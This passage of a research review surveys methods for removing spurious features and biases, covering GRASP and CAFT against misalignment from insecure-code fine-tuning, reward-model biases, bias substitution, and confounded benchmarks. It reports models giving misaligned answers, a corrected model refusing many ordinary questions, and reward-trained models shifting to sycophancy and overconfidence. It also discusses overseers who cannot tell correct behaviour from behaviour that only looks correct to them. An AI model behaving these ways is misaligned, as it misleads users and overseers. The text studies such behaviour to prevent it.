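minus a term that shrinks with more data. Here $\bar\alpha_S$ is the strength of the trait's push, $\|\mu_T\|$ is that of the task, and $r_T$ is the number of directions the task uses. If the trait is five times as strong as the task and the task uses 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.92. If the two are equally strong and the task uses four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

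The strongest pattern is sometimes a desirable one. Fine-tuning a model to be polite could also push its weights in one consistent direction, and GRASP would then block the politeness. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it, so the method still depends on someone recognizing the trait.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code. Task performance is how often the model wrote vulnerable code when asked to complete a program, since the fine-tuning was meant to teach that.

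| | Misaligned answers (%) | Task performance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP, three passes over the data | 0.0 | 92.3 |

CAFT reduced task performance somewhat here, but removing activations doesn't always have this effect. In a test with bad medical advice, a version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions halved misalignment from 2.7% to 1.3% and raised the task score from 2.28 to 2.85 out of 5. GRASP cut misalignment further, to 0.5%, and left the task score at 2.28. Removing the directions only when the model answered questions reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 general questions.

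In a third test, the training data were financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics by 13.7 percentage points, and GRASP reduced this rise to 6.1 points. GRASP also improved the score for financial content from 0.77 to 0.99, but the model had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so GRASP recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

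### What would correct a model's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for unwanted concepts in image classifiers that they can't retrain. They cut small patches from the images that the model assigns to a class, then factor the patches' activations into two matrices with no negative entries. One matrix contains the concepts, and the other records how much of each concept each patch contains.

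They then take each misclassified image and shift its activations $a$ in the direction that reduces the model's error:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $L$ is the loss and $d$ is the step size. A waterbird on land already has the features of a waterbird. If the shift adds a "sea" concept, the model was probably relying on sea to recognize waterbirds. For landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds, the shift should remove the sea concept.

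A concept's score is the average of two changes after the shift: the increase in its frequency among missed members of the class, and the decrease in its frequency among images wrongly assigned to that class. For example, if the sea concept goes from appearing in 10% to 80% of missed waterbirds, and from 90% to 30% of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, its score is $(0.7+0.6)/2=0.65$.

Vitry and colleagues set concepts that scored above 0.55 to zero. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. Methods that retrain the model do far better, but this one requires no training. Scoring the concepts required class labels but no group labels. However, they chose the 0.55 threshold by comparing scores with the known backgrounds.

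The CelebA test reused the Waterbirds settings, which makes it fairer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave 45.4%, but with an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing the right concepts. The method also needs enough misclassified images to score the concepts, and a model may make few mistakes on data that resemble its training set.

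### Shortcuts written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have one language model propose shortcuts that a text classifier might use, then test whether the classifier really uses them:

1. Show GPT-4o training examples without their labels, and ask for surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
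2. Test whether each pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data, and repeat the test on another part.
3. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. Have GPT-4o edit examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a model from another company, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still holds.
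5. Measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

On MNLI, the procedure found ten patterns, including shared words and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither classifier relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not establish that a model uses it.

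Ravuru and Srivastava chose these classifiers because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use. GPT-4o's training data may have included that research, so its success on MNLI is weaker evidence than finding an undocumented shortcut would be. On CivilComments, the patterns covered six of the eight labeled identities and missed "male" and "female". They also included features outside the official groups, such as derogatory language and frequent use of "you".

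The patterns can also replace group labels. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. The published result with hand-labeled groups was 70.1%. Patterns based on single words gave 68.2% with the same statistical tests, and GPT-4o's suggestions gave 65.1% without them. But with a different correction method, single words did better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

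The best correction also depended on the task. Retraining the last layer worked best on CivilComments but was no better than standard training on HANS, which tests whether shared words mislead a model. Training BERT alongside a deliberately biased model raised accuracy on HANS by about 12.6 points, to 65.0%.

Ravuru and Srivastava checked their causal test on film reviews. Many words predicted whether a review was positive, but removing them while preserving the review's sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test counted as a shortcut. The researchers had expected this because sentiment words are relevant to the task. They ran this check only once, with one classifier.

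People checked 100 of the edited examples and found that 94 kept their correct label. But an edit often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. The method also can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as a simple test on the text, such as writing style or topic.

### Neutral pairs for reward models

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. If $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer is $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. If people in the training data tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself.

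Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one quality at a time. Pairs of original and rewritten answers teach the reward model to respond to that quality. Crome also adds *neutral pairs*, which match two existing answers with a question that neither addresses and are labeled as ties.

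The training penalty for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reward unequal scores.) Suppose a reward model adds one point per hundred words. Given an irrelevant question and answers of 300 and 100 words, it would predict an 88% preference for the longer answer. The penalty would be 1.13, compared with a minimum of 0.69, so training would reduce the reward for length.

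A neutral pair is similar to a negative control. Neither answer addresses the question at all, so the target, how well an answer addresses the question, is about the same for both. Length, formatting and tone still vary as they do in real answers. Researchers don't have to name these features, whereas they have to choose the corruption when they make corrupted copies of images.

The comparison has limits, however. Two irrelevant answers can still differ in quality, because some qualities don't depend on the question. For example, one answer might politely decline to help while the other contains dangerous instructions. A reward model might also favor length only in on-topic answers. Neutral pairs would then show no preference for length, just as untreated cells can show no batch effect when treated cells have one.

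Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table shows the percentage of the time each reward model chose the better answer on RewardBench. "Hard chat" contains difficult conversational questions.

| | Average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
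| RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

These models compared two answers directly. When the models scored each answer separately, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to two points, and Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat.

reWordBench is a more relevant test because it changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning. Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change, although its training had not targeted any of them. It also kept an advantage when a weaker language model wrote the rubrics and rewrites. Its average was then 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for standard training.

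The researchers also tried other kinds of neutral pairs. For one kind, they paired an answer with its paraphrase, which is closer to a replicate than to a negative control, but a paraphrase may change the content as well as the style. For another, they rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one. These pairs gave the best results on reWordBench, while pairs that used irrelevant questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Adding any kind of neutral pair gave better results than training with the rubric-based rewrites alone.

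Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the error from the rubric-based rewrites grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a real quality doesn't change any spurious feature. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails in practice, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. They use irrelevant questions partly to address this.

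### When one correction creates another bias

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five good reward models and found that they still had the familiar biases towards length, overconfidence and *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. They also found biases towards particular models' writing styles and biases related to the order of the answers. A simple linear correction reduced some biases but not others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a set of named biases, but acknowledges that it is unclear how well the method would work on new ones.

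*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to discover a reward model's biases before removing them. A language model proposed explanations for a reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers, and explanations that weren't supported by tests with altered answers were discarded. Six suspected biases remained, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against them improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability.

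The Whac-A-Mole problem affects reward models too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. As the penalty increased, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty had neither effect. Shorter answers might have contributed to the lower accuracy by leaving less room for reasoning, but the rise in confidence fits the researchers' explanation that the model had shifted to another feature that the reward model scored highly.

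Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out, even if the true quality of every answer is known. A simplified version of their setting shows why. Suppose the length and confidence of a model's answers follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two with weights $g$. Training then shifts the averages by

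$$\frac{\Sigma g}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Removing the weight on length, $g_1$, changes average confidence by $-\Sigma_{12}g_1/\beta$. If longer answers tend to express more doubt, $\Sigma_{12}$ is negative and confidence rises. The size of the change depends on the starting model's own answers, which a fixed test set written by other models doesn't contain.

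They also tested a published correction for length. On a standard set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models preferred shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whether that had been for longer or shorter answers.

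Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to rule out that one bias had replaced another. They note that their procedure covers only the features it measures, so a replacement bias could still involve a factor that nobody thought to measure.

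### Whether people recognize what they are shown

Vitry and colleagues found a suspected concept for CelebA's blond class that an automatic tool labeled "human hair", "hair" and "body hair". An overseer who read only those labels would probably keep the concept, because hair is relevant to the task. But the image patches suggested that the concept responded to the shape and length of hair, which correlate with gender, and not to its color.

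The method found partial clues to gender, such as hair length, eyeshadow and lips. It did not find gender as a single concept, because gender is spread across the whole face and no small patch contains it. Each clue correlated only weakly with the gender labels, but removing the suspected concepts together improved the result. An overseer looking for a single "gender" feature would have missed these clues.

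Large models have too many features for people to interpret by hand, so *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to name each feature from text that activates it. It then classifies features as positive or negative according to whether they correlate with human preferences. This classification can't separate good qualities from spurious ones, because a bias towards length would also correlate with human preferences.

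Sometimes the overseer has to decide what should count as a bias. One of the six suspected biases in *RewardExplainer* was a preference for answers that put numbers on their uncertainty. Such numbers can be meaningless, but they can also be useful and accurate. Training a reward model to ignore them could worsen the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

Human or machine judges may share the bias they are supposed to detect. Ravuru and Srivastava used models from two companies partly to reduce this risk, but models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes. Marks and colleagues raise a more serious version of the problem. If training data contain only cases where good behavior and the overseer's approval coincide, the overseer can't tell from the labels which one the model has learned. Inspecting the model's features could help, but only if the overseer can distinguish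 a feature for "correct" from one for "looks correct to the overseer".

### Bias tests that have hidden factors of their own

Researchers who correct a model also need a reliable way to measure the result. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four collections of photographs used to test whether models treat men and women differently. Men and women in these photographs tend to appear with different objects and in different places. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. A classifier given only the lighting did little better than chance on three of the four collections.

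The researchers showed models photographs of people and asked neutral questions, such as whether the person could become a teacher. Their bias score was the difference between how often a model answered "yes" for men and for women. They then altered the photographs without changing the person's apparent gender and measured the relative change in the score.

Hiding 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's bias score by an average of 20%. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one collection. Changes in lighting usually had little effect, which suggests that altering a picture isn't enough by itself to change the score. The changes also affected comparisons between models, and on one collection Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when objects were hidden.

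Some of the large percentage changes come from small starting values. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 is a 100% change but may matter little in practice, and Hirota and colleagues excluded only scores below 0.005. The experiment also doesn't establish which score is closer to the truth, since a blurred photograph is not necessarily a fairer test than the original.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such correlations. Nobody can label every feature of a photograph, removing everything related to gender may remove useful information, and artificial images bring biases of their own. They recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when the pictures change, and suggest combining the two numbers as

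$$\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative change and $\alpha$ sets how much stability matters. They say that a model with a bias of 0.05 and a change of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a change of 50%. With $\alpha=1$, however, the combined scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model still looks better. The formula agrees with their judgment only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2.
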